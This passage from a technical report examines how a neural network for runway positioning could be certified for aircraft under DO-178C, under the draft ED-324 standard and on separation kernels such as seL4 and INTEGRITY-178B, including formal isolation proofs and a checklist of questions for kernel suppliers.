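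That argument requires partitioning, because a network that could corrupt the checker would not be independent of it. The checker also needs its independent position source, so partitioning alone is not enough. Whether the safety case can rely this heavily on a checker also depends on how well the checker recognises a wrong position.

### The objectives a neural network cannot meet

DO-178C was written for programs whose developers know why each line is there. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record links between each step in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and any line of code back to the reason it exists.

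If a hand-written program must report no position when the runway is out of view, a reviewer can find the lines that test for this. A network's behaviour, however, comes from all its weights together. Even the very small network that Paul and colleagues used has more than 2,000 weights, and none corresponds to "runway out of view". Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) concluded in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a trained network can't meet the standard's traceability objectives.

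Code coverage fails in a different way, because a network passes too easily. It measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision go both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. For example, if a program extends the flaps only when the speed is low and the pilot has moved the lever, the tests must show that the flaps don't extend if either condition alone is false. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

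A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with few decisions in the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. If a network has learned to mistake a straight road for a runway, a coverage tool won't detect the mistake, because it is in the weights. Researchers have proposed measuring how many of the network's neurons respond strongly during testing, but Dmitriev and colleagues thought such measures needed further work before anyone could tie them to assurance levels.

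DO-178C lets developers load tables of settings separately from the program, but it requires them to verify all the behaviour that results from a table's contents. This is practical for a short list of engine limits. Developers could try to get around the requirements above by treating a network's weights as a table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judged this verification impossible for a large network.

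### What Level D leaves out

The same 2021 analysis found a certification route that works at Level D. Engineers write ordinary requirements for the network as the high-level requirements. They train the network before software development begins, then use it as the low-level requirements, because its arithmetic is precise enough to program from directly. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or code coverage, so the objectives that a network can't meet don't apply.

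The remaining Level D objectives, such as testing the program against its requirements on the target computer, apply to a network much as they do to any other program. Dmitriev and colleagues also assumed that the weights stay fixed in flight.

The argument is sound within its scope, but it works because Level D doesn't require engineers to understand the network. They understand it no better than before, which is tolerable when the worst result is a minor nuisance. The argument gives no reason to expect that the method will work at Level C.

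The analysis also set aside the objective of confirming partitioning integrity, because it covered only Level D software and there was no other level to separate it from. That reason does not apply to a runway network that shares a computer with Level A flight control.

The runway-sign case study tested the method. The researchers used a flight simulator to generate pictures of signs at four airports and selected 500: 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from videos of taxiing aircraft. The network had to find at least 95 per cent of the signs. A detection counted if it gave the right type of sign and the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half.

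Early versions did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The researchers traced most failures to conditions with too few training images and to errors in the recorded sign positions. After corrections, the result on the combined synthetic and real test images exceeded 99 per cent. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that the method can meet all the necessary Level D objectives.

Fifty real pictures are not much evidence that the network met the requirement, which allowed an error rate of 5 per cent. Even if it had made no mistakes on 50 randomly chosen pictures with one sign each, the result would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate was below about 6 per cent. The researchers later used the real images for further training, so those images can no longer serve as an independent test. They ran the tests on a desktop computer and fairly described the study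 as a demonstration of the concept.

The FAA has since agreed to a Level D method for a real product. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose this function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, training data, permitted operating conditions and test results to the FAA. The FAA recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, a document it uses for questions that existing guidance doesn't settle. It did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was one part of a larger program.

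### An argument for Level A

Paul and colleagues attempted the hardest case, using a system similar to the runway system described here. The FAA sponsored their report but has not adopted it as policy. In their system, three cameras each feed a separate neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

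For the AI component, the report uses the Overarching Properties instead of DO-178C's objectives. The FAA and NASA are considering these three properties as another way to show that unconventional software is acceptable. The specified behaviour must be what people want, the software must behave as specified in foreseeable conditions, and any part of it that the specification doesn't require must do no unacceptable harm. The rest of the system can be certified under the usual standards.

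The last property is difficult for a network, since nobody can point to the parts that the specification doesn't require. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to identify every way the network's behaviour could contribute to harm, and to deal with each one either in the network component or in whatever receives its output. They accept that a network will sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image and that the component can't always detect this. So they require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row.

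The report describes a single trained network for the study. If all three cameras feed copies of it, the copies may make the same mistake at once, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it. On simulated images, the network's average squared error at night was four to six times as large as in the other conditions, so darkness could plausibly affect all three copies at once. Unless engineers could rule that out, the FAA would count the three errors as a single failure, and a single failure is not allowed to be catastrophic. Separate partitions would not help, because the errors would come from the copies' shared training, not from shared memory.

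Paul and colleagues call the three-way comparison a simple example and list several open questions, including how to quantify a network's probability of failure. Without that number, engineers can't include the network in the calculation that is supposed to show a rate of one catastrophe per billion hours. The report offers a structure for a Level A argument but does not yet supply the evidence for it.

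### The rules in December 2026

No regulator or standards body has finished its rules for machine learning on aircraft, and the drafts stop well short of Level A.

#### Europe

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, began with guidance in concept papers that sort AI systems by how much authority they have: Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them and Level 3 covers advanced automation. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, so a Level 1 adviser can still need a high assurance level if bad advice could cause serious harm.

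In Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to show that training data suit the intended conditions and to give measurable limits on how badly a network may perform on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and no machine-learning component that contains Level A or B software or hardware. It also will not lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic.

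Its guidance also limits the credit for reuse. Developers who move a network to a different processor or change the software it runs on have to analyse which evidence still applies, because partitioning protects that evidence only from changes in other partitions.

EASA then began the process of making binding rules in November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for three months of comment, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies systems by their authority and then adjusts the assurance requirements according to their effect on safety, as it does for conventional systems. It planned a second proposal for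 2026 to connect this general framework to the existing aviation regulations.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed it as proposed.

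#### The United States

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, such as the Collins altitude adviser, before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed before flight, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and starts with learned systems.

The FAA's research has paid more attention to architecture. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA report published in June 2026, covers work done between 2021 and 2024. It assessed run-time assurance, which means checking an unproven component as it runs and switching to a proven backup when necessary, and looked at plans for continuing safely after a failure. The report still called for new standards and certification processes specific to AI, so it did not treat these protections as sufficient.

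#### The joint standard

Both regulators are waiting for ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE are developing it in a joint committee formed in 2019. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still described ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

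According to slides on the seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with known answers, and that do not change in operation. The highest level it covers is C. It excludes security and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue. EUROCAE expects a preparatory report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

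The draft adds a layer for machine learning between the system standards and the software and hardware standards, much as DO-297 did for shared computers. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the software and hardware standards remain unchanged. A designer would therefore still claim credit for partitioning under DO-178C and DO-297. The FAA has reservations because the draft concentrates on how developers build a network. The agency wants more evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much small changes in input affect its output.

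#### What this permits for the runway network

A runway network that only drives a display could follow the Level D method now, with the altitude adviser as a precedent in the United States. An advisory version at Level C is within the limits of both EASA's initial policy and the draft standard, but its developers would have to agree the details with the regulator while ED-324 is unpublished.

There is no accepted way to certify an AI component that feeds directly into flight control at Level A, so a designer has to rely on architecture. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), writes that without architectural mitigation it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the gaps in assurance for AI. With a Level A checker between the network and flight control, ARP4754A might allow Level C for the network, the highest level the new standard covers. Whether regulators would agree is uncertain.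 The slides set the limit by the level of the machine-learning item, which would favour this design, but they also say that the standard can't be used if the hazard assessment results in anything above Level C. A designer would need to agree with the regulator on which reading applies before building the system around it.

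## Judging the evidence for a separation kernel

Every design for the runway network so far relies on a kernel that confines the network whatever the network does. Attacking a kernel cannot prove that it will always confine the network, because failed attacks show only that the kernel withstood those attempts. *Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) cites a large system that testers had broken into. Repairing the flaws took 10 to 15 person-years and more than 250 changes to the operating system. Testers then broke into the repaired system in less than one person-week.

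Suppliers therefore also offer mathematical proofs and certificates. These can be strong evidence, but they cover only particular properties of particular kernel versions, and an assessor has to find out which.

### Proof of separability

Rushby's method, proof of separability, compares the shared computer with the separate computers it replaces. For each partition, engineers describe a private computer that runs only that partition. They then define the partition's view, the part of the shared computer's state that corresponds to the private computer's state. The view includes the processor's registers while the partition is running and the kernel's saved copies of its registers while it is waiting.

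The kernel isolates its partitions if every view behaves exactly as the private computer would. Rushby reduced this requirement to six conditions. In a slightly simplified version of his notation:

- s and t are states of the shared computer, meaning the contents of all its memory and registers at one moment.
- Φ_c(s) is partition c's view of state s.
- active(s) is the partition running in state s.
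- op(s) is the state after the computer carries out operation op, and op_c is the matching operation on c's private computer.
- input(s, i) is the state after devices deliver input i, and output(s) is what the devices emit in state s.
- part(c, i) is the portion of an input or output that belongs to c's devices.
- nextop(s) is the operation that the computer will carry out next.

| | Requirement | Notation |
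|---|---|---|
| 1 | The running partition's view changes as its private computer would | If active(s) = c, then Φ_c(op(s)) = op_c(Φ_c(s)) |
| 2 | A waiting partition's view stays the same while another partition runs | If active(s) ≠ c, then Φ_c(op(s)) = Φ_c(s) |
| 3 | An input's effect on a view depends only on the input and the earlier view | If Φ_c(s) = Φ_c(t), then Φ_c(input(s, i)) = Φ_c(input(t, i)) |
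| 4 | Input to other partitions' devices does not affect the view | If part(c, i) = part(c, j), then Φ_c(input(s, i)) = Φ_c(input(s, j)) |
| 5 | What a partition's devices emit depends only on its view | If Φ_c(s) = Φ_c(t), then part(c, output(s)) = part(c, output(t)) |
| 6 | The running partition's next operation depends only on its view | If active(s) = active(t) = c and Φ_c(s) = Φ_c(t), then nextop(s) = nextop(t) |

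Suppose c is the autopilot. Under condition 2, no instruction in the runway network may alter the autopilot's memory. Condition 4 requires the autopilot's view to stay the same when a camera image arrives for the network. Under condition 6, nothing in the network's memory may make the autopilot resume at the wrong instruction, which could happen if the kernel mishandled an interrupt.

The four conditions on devices and the choice of operations are also needed because, without them, an engineer could "prove" any kernel secure by giving every partition a view with a single, unchanging state. They rule out such a view because it could not account for what the partition's devices emit or which operation comes next.

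None of the six conditions refers to the program inside a partition. If a kernel satisfies them, it isolates a neural network as well as it isolates a one-page program, and nobody has to specify what the network computes. However, the conditions do not limit how long a partition waits to run, so timing leaks need separate treatment.

### A switch that leaves one register behind

A small version of Rushby's toy kernel shows how checking the conditions reveals an error. It has two partitions (RED and BLACK), a processor with two registers, and a save area for each partition. The running partition gives up the processor with the SWAP operation, which copies the registers into that partition's save area and loads the other partition's saved values.

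At the start, RED is running with 7 and 3 in the registers. BLACK's save area holds 20 and 40, and RED's holds 1 and 9, left over from the last time RED waited.

| | Processor registers | RED's save area | BLACK's save area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 7, 3 | 1, 9 | 20, 40 |
| After a correct switch | 20, 40 | 7, 3 | 20, 40 |
| After a switch that does not reload the second register | 20, 3 | 7, 3 | 20, 40 |

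A correct SWAP changes neither view. RED's view is 7 and 3 both before the switch, when those values are in the processor, and afterwards, when they are in RED's save area. BLACK's view remains 20 and 40 as its values move from its save area into the processor.

Now suppose the programmer leaves out the instruction that reloads the second register. BLACK's view changes from (20, 40) to (20, 3). RED was active when SWAP began, so BLACK's view should not have changed, and condition 2 fails:

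Φ_BLACK(SWAP(s)) = (20, 3), but Φ_BLACK(s) = (20, 40).

RED has passed the number 3 to BLACK without a permitted channel. If BLACK is the autopilot, the error is also a safety fault, because the autopilot continues calculating with the wrong number. RED's view is still correct. If the programmer had instead forgotten to save the second register, RED's view would have become (7, 9), and condition 1 would have failed for RED.

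Rushby's full version also has registers that determine which memory the running partition can reach. If SWAP failed to reload one of those, BLACK could read or overwrite RED's memory.

Programmers make mistakes when they write separation kernels. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) describes the verification of PROSPER, a research kernel for two partitions. The researchers found that the kernel did not correctly restore some processor flags when it switched partitions and did not clear registers after starting up.

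#### What older methods miss

Rushby tried two existing verification methods on his toy kernel. The first proves that each partition can reach only its own memory. The proof still held after he deleted the instructions that save and restore the general registers, even though the kernel then leaked their contents at every switch. The second labels each variable with its owner and looks for operations that move information between owners. It rejects even a correct SWAP operation, because any partition switch has to handle both partitions' registers.

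Checking each operation separately is not enough either. Rushby described an alternative to SWAP that sets the registers to zero for the next partition instead of restoring them. A kernel with either operation alone is secure, because a waiting partition's registers will have predictable values when it resumes. If the kernel offers both, RED can signal BLACK by choosing between them. Such a kernel fails Condition 2, because RED's choice can change BLACK's view.

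Describing each partition's private computer can expose a leak before anyone attempts the proof. In Rushby's first version of the toy kernel, partitions could claim free blocks of memory by number. RED could send a signal by taking or releasing block 0, and BLACK could receive it by trying to claim the same block. No description of BLACK's private computer could specify whether the claim would succeed, because that depended on RED. Rushby removed the leak by giving each partition a permanent set of blocks.

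### Cutting the permitted channels

The six conditions require complete isolation, but the runway system needs six channels. Rushby dealt with this by cutting the permitted channels and then proving that the partitions are isolated.

A channel in software is ultimately a memory location, X, that one partition writes and another reads. Suppose the RED partition has an operation WRITE that copies a register into X, and the BLACK partition has an operation READ that copies X into a register. Isolation fails because RED can affect BLACK through X. To remove the channel, the engineer makes a modified kernel in which WRITE uses a new location, X1, and READ uses another, X2, with nothing connecting the two.

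If the modified kernel satisfies all six conditions, X was the only channel between RED and BLACK. If SWAP still left a register behind, condition 2 would fail even after the cut, revealing the undeclared channel. For the runway system, the engineer would cut all six channels and prove that every partition was isolated.

Rushby acknowledged that this argument might look specious, because it proves something about one kernel and draws a conclusion about another. He replied that the two kernels differ only in the names of a few locations, so engineers can understand the difference completely. Renaming the wrong references may prevent an engineer from completing the proof, but it cannot make a leaky kernel pass the proof.

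The method shows which channels exist, but a receiver can still use a channel unsafely. Suppose the checker reads a position from X, accepts it, then reads X again to copy the position to flight control. The network could change X between the two reads. Rushby described the same problem for the censor in his encryption device. The checker can avoid this danger by reading each position once into its own memory, or the kernel can prevent changes during the check.

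### What a memory segment may depend on

In *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins set out a security policy meant to be easier to use in proofs about whole systems (Greve and Wilding, 2003). Engineers call it GWV after Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet, whom Zhao also credits.

The policy divides memory into named segments and assigns them to partitions. For each segment g, the designer lists the segments that may directly affect it, which the policy calls dia(g). The permitted sources at any moment are the segments that are on this list and also belong to the running partition:

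D = dia(g) ∩ segs(current(s))

Now take two states, s and t, in which the same partition is running, g has the same contents, and every segment in D has the same contents. The policy requires g to have the same contents after one step from either state:

If current(s) = current(t), select(g, s) = select(g, t) and selectlist(D, s) = selectlist(D, t), then select(g, next(s)) = select(g, next(t)).

After one step, therefore, a segment's contents can depend only on its previous contents, on which partition is running, and on that partition's permitted segments. For example, suppose g is the port that carries positions to the checker. While the network runs, g may depend on the segment where the network prepares its estimate. D is empty while the maintenance log runs, so nothing in the log's memory can influence g.

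Greve and Wilding proved that three properties other researchers had proposed follow from this rule:

- **No exfiltration.** A running partition cannot affect a segment that the policy does not allow it to affect.
- **No infiltration.** Other partitions' memory cannot affect the running partition's own segments.
- **Mediation.** Any change to a segment depends only on that segment and the running partition's memory.

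Because the rule applies to segments, a designer can let a partition receive messages in one segment while protecting its program in another. Rushby's six conditions, by contrast, apply to each partition's view as a whole.

#### Using the policy to prove a firewall

Greve and Wilding also showed how to combine the policy with a guard. In their example, partition b must never contain sensitive data. Only one of its segments, "outbox", accepts data from another partition, and only a firewall partition, f, can write there. They assumed that f never puts sensitive data into the outbox, and proved that if b starts without sensitive data, it will never contain any.

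The runway system needs an argument of the same form, with the checker as the firewall and flight control as b. The kernel supplier would prove that the kernel enforces the policy, the integrator would check the list of permitted influences, and the checker's developers would prove that the checker passes on only positions that meet its acceptance rule. The result would not require any assumption about the neural network.

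According to Zhao, the original policy applies only where the schedule is strictly fixed and programs in the partitions cannot influence the kernel's internal state. The policy's developers later produced more general versions.

### The AAMP7 processor

Rockwell Collins applied the policy to its AAMP7, a processor with a separation kernel built into its microcode, the low-level instructions that carry out ordinary machine instructions. The processor also has hardware to protect memory and time each partition's turn. In *A High-Assurance Partitioned Development Environment*, Greve, Wilding and colleagues (2003) argued that microcode is the simplest level at which to implement and verify separation, because separation there does not depend on the software above it.

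Zhao describes the proof for a later version, the AAMP7G. The engineers modelled how each line of the relevant microcode changes the state that matters for partitioning. They also wrote a simpler, abstract model and proved that it meets the policy and that the detailed model corresponds to it. The models took about 3,000 lines in the language of ACL2, a program that checks proofs.

A proof about a detailed model of a processor's microcode is stronger evidence than a proof about a design document, because the model follows the microcode so closely. A reviewer still has to confirm that each line of the model correctly describes the corresponding line of microcode, and the proof does not apply to any other processor.

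### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a general-purpose microkernel, a small kernel that leaves services such as file systems to programs outside it. It controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens, held in the kernel, that each name an object and the rights to use it. A program without a capability for a piece of memory cannot reach that memory.

In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the first proof that seL4's code matches its specification. Zhao reports that the project found 160 bugs in about 8,700 lines of C code, 16 during testing and 144 during verification of the code.

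The seL4 project and its contributors have since proved further properties for some versions:

- **Functional correctness.** The C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. This also rules out common errors such as buffer overflows.
- **Integrity.** A program cannot change data without authorisation.
- **Confidentiality.** A program cannot learn information from another without authorisation, apart from leaks that the model of the hardware leaves out.
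- **Binary correctness.** The machine code does what the C code describes, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

Integrity matters most for the runway system, because the network must not alter flight control or the checker. Confidentiality would matter if the camera images were secret.

The integrity and confidentiality results depend on how engineers configure the system. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow the writes. For confidentiality, the researchers added a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed turn, and they required that interrupts not reach partitions at unpredictable times. The confidentiality proof covers only partitions on that fixed schedule, not every pair of programs on seL4. Zhao puts the effort for this proof alone at roughly 51 person-months.

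The proofs also differ between processors. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with an announcement by Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs. The last column shows whether the verified version uses the processor's hypervisor mode, which helps a kernel host complete operating systems such as Linux.

| Processor family and test board | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C | Hypervisor mode |
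|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Arm, Jetson TX2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without an optimised message path | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |

A supplier who runs the neural network under Linux on a 64-bit x86 processor can't rely on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. In June 2026, Proofcraft announced that it had verified a RISC-V version of seL4 with extensions for mixing programs of different criticality.

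### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the system that the proofs take for granted. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, and about 1,200 lines that start it. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts and that the kernel correctly manages caches and the processor's store of recent address translations.

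The proofs assume that only the processor and its memory management unit access memory directly, or that any other device that does so behaves correctly. This assumption matters particularly for the camera if it copies images straight into memory. None of the proofs for seL4's listed configurations covers an IOMMU, so engineers would need separate evidence about the IOMMU and the code that sets it up, or a verified camera driver.

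seL4's confidentiality proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data but not timing leaks. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing leaks, proofs for concurrent execution and a better model of address translation as work in progress.

The seL4 project's record suggests that these assumptions deserve attention. The project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code and the unverified multicore versions. These are the project's own reports, but the contrast is what one would expect if the proofs were sound and the remaining risk lay outside them.

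#### Whether to trust the proof checker

The seL4 proofs also depend on Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks them. The project considers an error there very unlikely, because only a small part of Isabelle has to be correct and a separate tool can recheck the proofs.

Recent experience with Lean, another proof checker, makes independent rechecking look more worthwhile. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have been very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, including the core that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean now includes four additional checkers, and its developers have proved one of them consistent. These vulnerabilities do not indicate an error in Isabelle or in seL4's proofs, but an assessor can reasonably ask for a second check, which takes little work compared with writing the proof.

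#### The falling cost of proof

The effort of full verification has long been a reason to verify only part of a kernel. Zhao describes a quicker project on ED, a kernel of about 3,000 lines for embedded devices. In about 11 weeks, its engineers wrote a short specification, proved that it kept data separate, and related the code to it. They saved time by setting aside code that matched nothing in the specification. That makes the result weaker than seL4's, because the engineers could have wrongly set aside code with a flaw, which the proof would then not cover.

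AI is now reducing the work needed to write proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging service, down to its machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. To accept the result, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A kernel supplier could use similar methods. An assessor would then spend less time checking the proof and more time checking whether the specification states the right property.

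### The US protection profile and EAL6+

A certificate records an outside evaluator's judgement of a product and its evidence. The Common Criteria grades the rigour of that evidence on seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. These security grades are separate from the safety levels in DO-178C, so an EAL6 certificate does not show that a kernel meets Level A.

The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate published the US requirements for separation kernels in the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes the 2007 profile as the first US government-sanctioned profile for a high-robustness product.

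The profile let designers set rules for whole partitions and finer rules for individual programs and resources. When both applied, a program could write to a resource only if the partition rule allowed it and no finer rule forbade it. In the runway system, a partition rule could let the network send data to the checker, and finer rules could restrict it to one port.

#### What evaluators examined in INTEGRITY-178B

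Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B received a certificate at EAL6+ on 1 September 2008. The plus sign means the evaluation included some requirements beyond EAL6. Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second certificate, for a later version, in March 2011.

Zhao lists the main technical evidence that Green Hills supplied: a formal statement of the security policy, a formal description of the kernel's interfaces, high-level and low-level designs in a less strict notation, and arguments connecting all of these.

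The engineers used a later version of the GWV policy because INTEGRITY-178B's schedule was too flexible for the original. They described every permitted information flow through the kernel as a graph. They compared a model of the kernel with a second model that received information only through the graph. If both models always give the same results, the graph includes every flow that affects the results.

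The model follows the hardware-independent C code closely enough for reviewers to compare the two piece by piece. It does not cover the hardware-dependent code, which evaluators reviewed by hand. This code includes some of the operations where a missed register or a wrong memory setting would do the most damage. The evaluation was therefore rigorous, but it was not a machine-checked proof of the whole kernel.

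Claims about the highest grades also conflict. Zhao wrote in 2015 that LynxSecure and the AAMP7G had EAL7 certificates. In Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, called INTEGRITY-178 the only operating system with a certificate at EAL6 or higher. His claim could leave out the AAMP7G because it is a processor, but LynxSecure is software, so an assessor should ask to see its certificate.

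#### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* lists cost, scalability and keeping the evidence up to date among the difficulties that led to the profile's withdrawal in 2011. According to Aviation Today, the agency still called separation kernels a sound choice for security-critical systems and advised developers to keep using the profile as a reference, so the withdrawal does not show that the certified kernels were insecure.

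The profile's withdrawal left the old certificates without a clear process for updates. Markus Jastroch, a spokesman for the rival supplier SYSGO, said in 2020 that, to his company's knowledge, nobody had maintained certificates under the profile since its withdrawal. Any vulnerabilities found since then would remain in the certified versions.

Jaenicke conceded this was technically correct but called it irrelevant. He said the public list of known vulnerabilities contained none for INTEGRITY-178 and that Green Hills gave customers updated evidence for each demanding project. Both men were defending their own products. The absence of public vulnerabilities is encouraging, but it could also mean that few outsiders have been able to examine the kernel. For the runway system, a certificate from 2011 would be useful background, but the decision would depend on the evidence for the version that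 will fly.

### How much code there is to check

Published kernel sizes need a date because the code changes. These figures come from the two surveys by Zhao and his colleagues:

| Kernel | Approximate lines of code | Source and year |
|---|---|---|
| PROSPER | 750 | Zhao, 2015 |
| ED | 3,000 | Zhao, 2015 |
| Muen | 4,000 | Zhao and colleagues, 2017 |
| POK | 7,000 | Zhao and colleagues, 2017 |
| XtratuM | 9,000 | Zhao and colleagues, 2017 |
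| seL4 | 9,000 | Zhao and colleagues, 2017 |
| PikeOS | Under 10,000 | Zhao and colleagues, 2017 |

The 2017 survey found no published size for INTEGRITY-178B. The kernels also do different amounts of work. PROSPER's verified system had only two partitions, while seL4 is a general-purpose kernel. These counts may also exclude some of the code that a complete system depends on, such as the driver for a camera with direct memory access.

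A small kernel can still leak information. Zhao reports that researchers who formally specified ARINC 653 communication found covert channels in the standard and in the XtratuM and POK kernels.

### Attacks on an unmanned helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers rebuilt the software on its mission computer so that seL4 separated the camera software from more important functions.

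*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a helicopter's computer. The attackers started with control of the camera software's partition and tried to reach the rest of the computer, but they did not get out of the partition. In a flight test in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, rogue camera software and a virus introduced on a USB stick during maintenance attacked the helicopter in the air. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

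The trial gave the attackers a partition, which made it a direct test of isolation. This setup resembles the runway system, where untrusted camera software shares a computer with critical software. However, the result shows only that one team failed to escape from one configuration in a limited time.

### Questions for a kernel supplier

Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system secure. An assessor for the runway system could ask any supplier the following:

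1. **Which version, processor and settings does the evidence cover?** If the aircraft will use a multicore processor or run Linux in a partition, the supplier should show that the evidence includes those features.
2. **What exactly does the proof establish?** A proof that one partition can't overwrite another's memory is useful for protecting flight control. It does not show that camera images stay secret.
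3. **Does the proof reach the machine code?** If it stops at a design or at the C code, the supplier needs other evidence for the remaining steps.
4. **Which code did people check by hand or leave out?** The assessor should ask specifically about start-up, interrupts and switching between partitions.
5. **What stops the camera from writing to the wrong memory?** The answer should identify the IOMMU, the code that configures it and the evidence for both.
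6. **How do the permitted channels get from the diagram into the kernel?** seL4 has a language for describing access rights and, for some configurations, a verified program that sets them up at start-up. Another supplier may rely on hand-written tables, which someone then has to check against the diagram.
7. **Can an outside team rerun the proof?** The assessor should ask for the proof files, the exact source code and, where possible, a check with a second tool.
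8. **What has changed since the certificate?** The supplier should list every later change and known vulnerability, and explain how it decided which evidence still applies.
9. **What can one partition do to another's timing?** If the proof does not cover this, the supplier should provide measurements from the actual computer, with programs in the other partitions deliberately causing as much delay as they can.
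10. **What access did attackers have when they tested the kernel?** A test that began with full control of one partition says more about isolation than one that began outside the computer. The supplier should also report whether the attackers could crash or slow anything beyond that partition.

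## Allocating memory, devices and processor time under ARINC 653

Rushby's 1999 Gold Standard requires a partitioned computer to contain faults as well as separate computers would. He divided this requirement into space partitioning and time partitioning. Space partitioning means that software in one partition can't change another's program or private data, either in memory or in transit, and can't operate another's private devices. Time partitioning means that software in one partition can't affect the service another gets from shared hardware. That service includes how often a partition gets the processor, how long it waits, how much the wait varies, and how fast the hardware works during its turn.

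Two spacecraft failed for lack of spatial partitioning. On Phobos I, a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. On Clementine, a software fault sent garbage data over a bus that had no check on its traffic, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* gives two definitions from certification authorities that help when partitions exchange data on purpose. A component is strictly protected from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and safely protected if any effects leave its safety properties intact. Flight control needs strict protection for its memory and processor time, but safe protection is enough for the positions it receives.

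ARINC 653 gives suppliers a common interface to such systems. ARINC's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface Part 1* (2005) defines the calls a program uses to control its scheduling and communication, so that a supplier can move the program to another computer with few changes. The current edition, SAE International's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 1, Required Services* (2024), has the same purpose. The standard makes the system integrator responsible for allocating resources to each partition.

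### Fixed memory regions

The integrator assigns each partition's memory before the system starts, and the interface has no call for requesting more. No two partitions may write to the same area. In an example by Lefebvre and colleagues, each of two partitions has one megabyte for its program, which it can read and execute but not change, and another for its data, which it can read and write but not execute. The runway network could also keep its weights in a read-only region, so that a bug in the surrounding code couldn't alter them.

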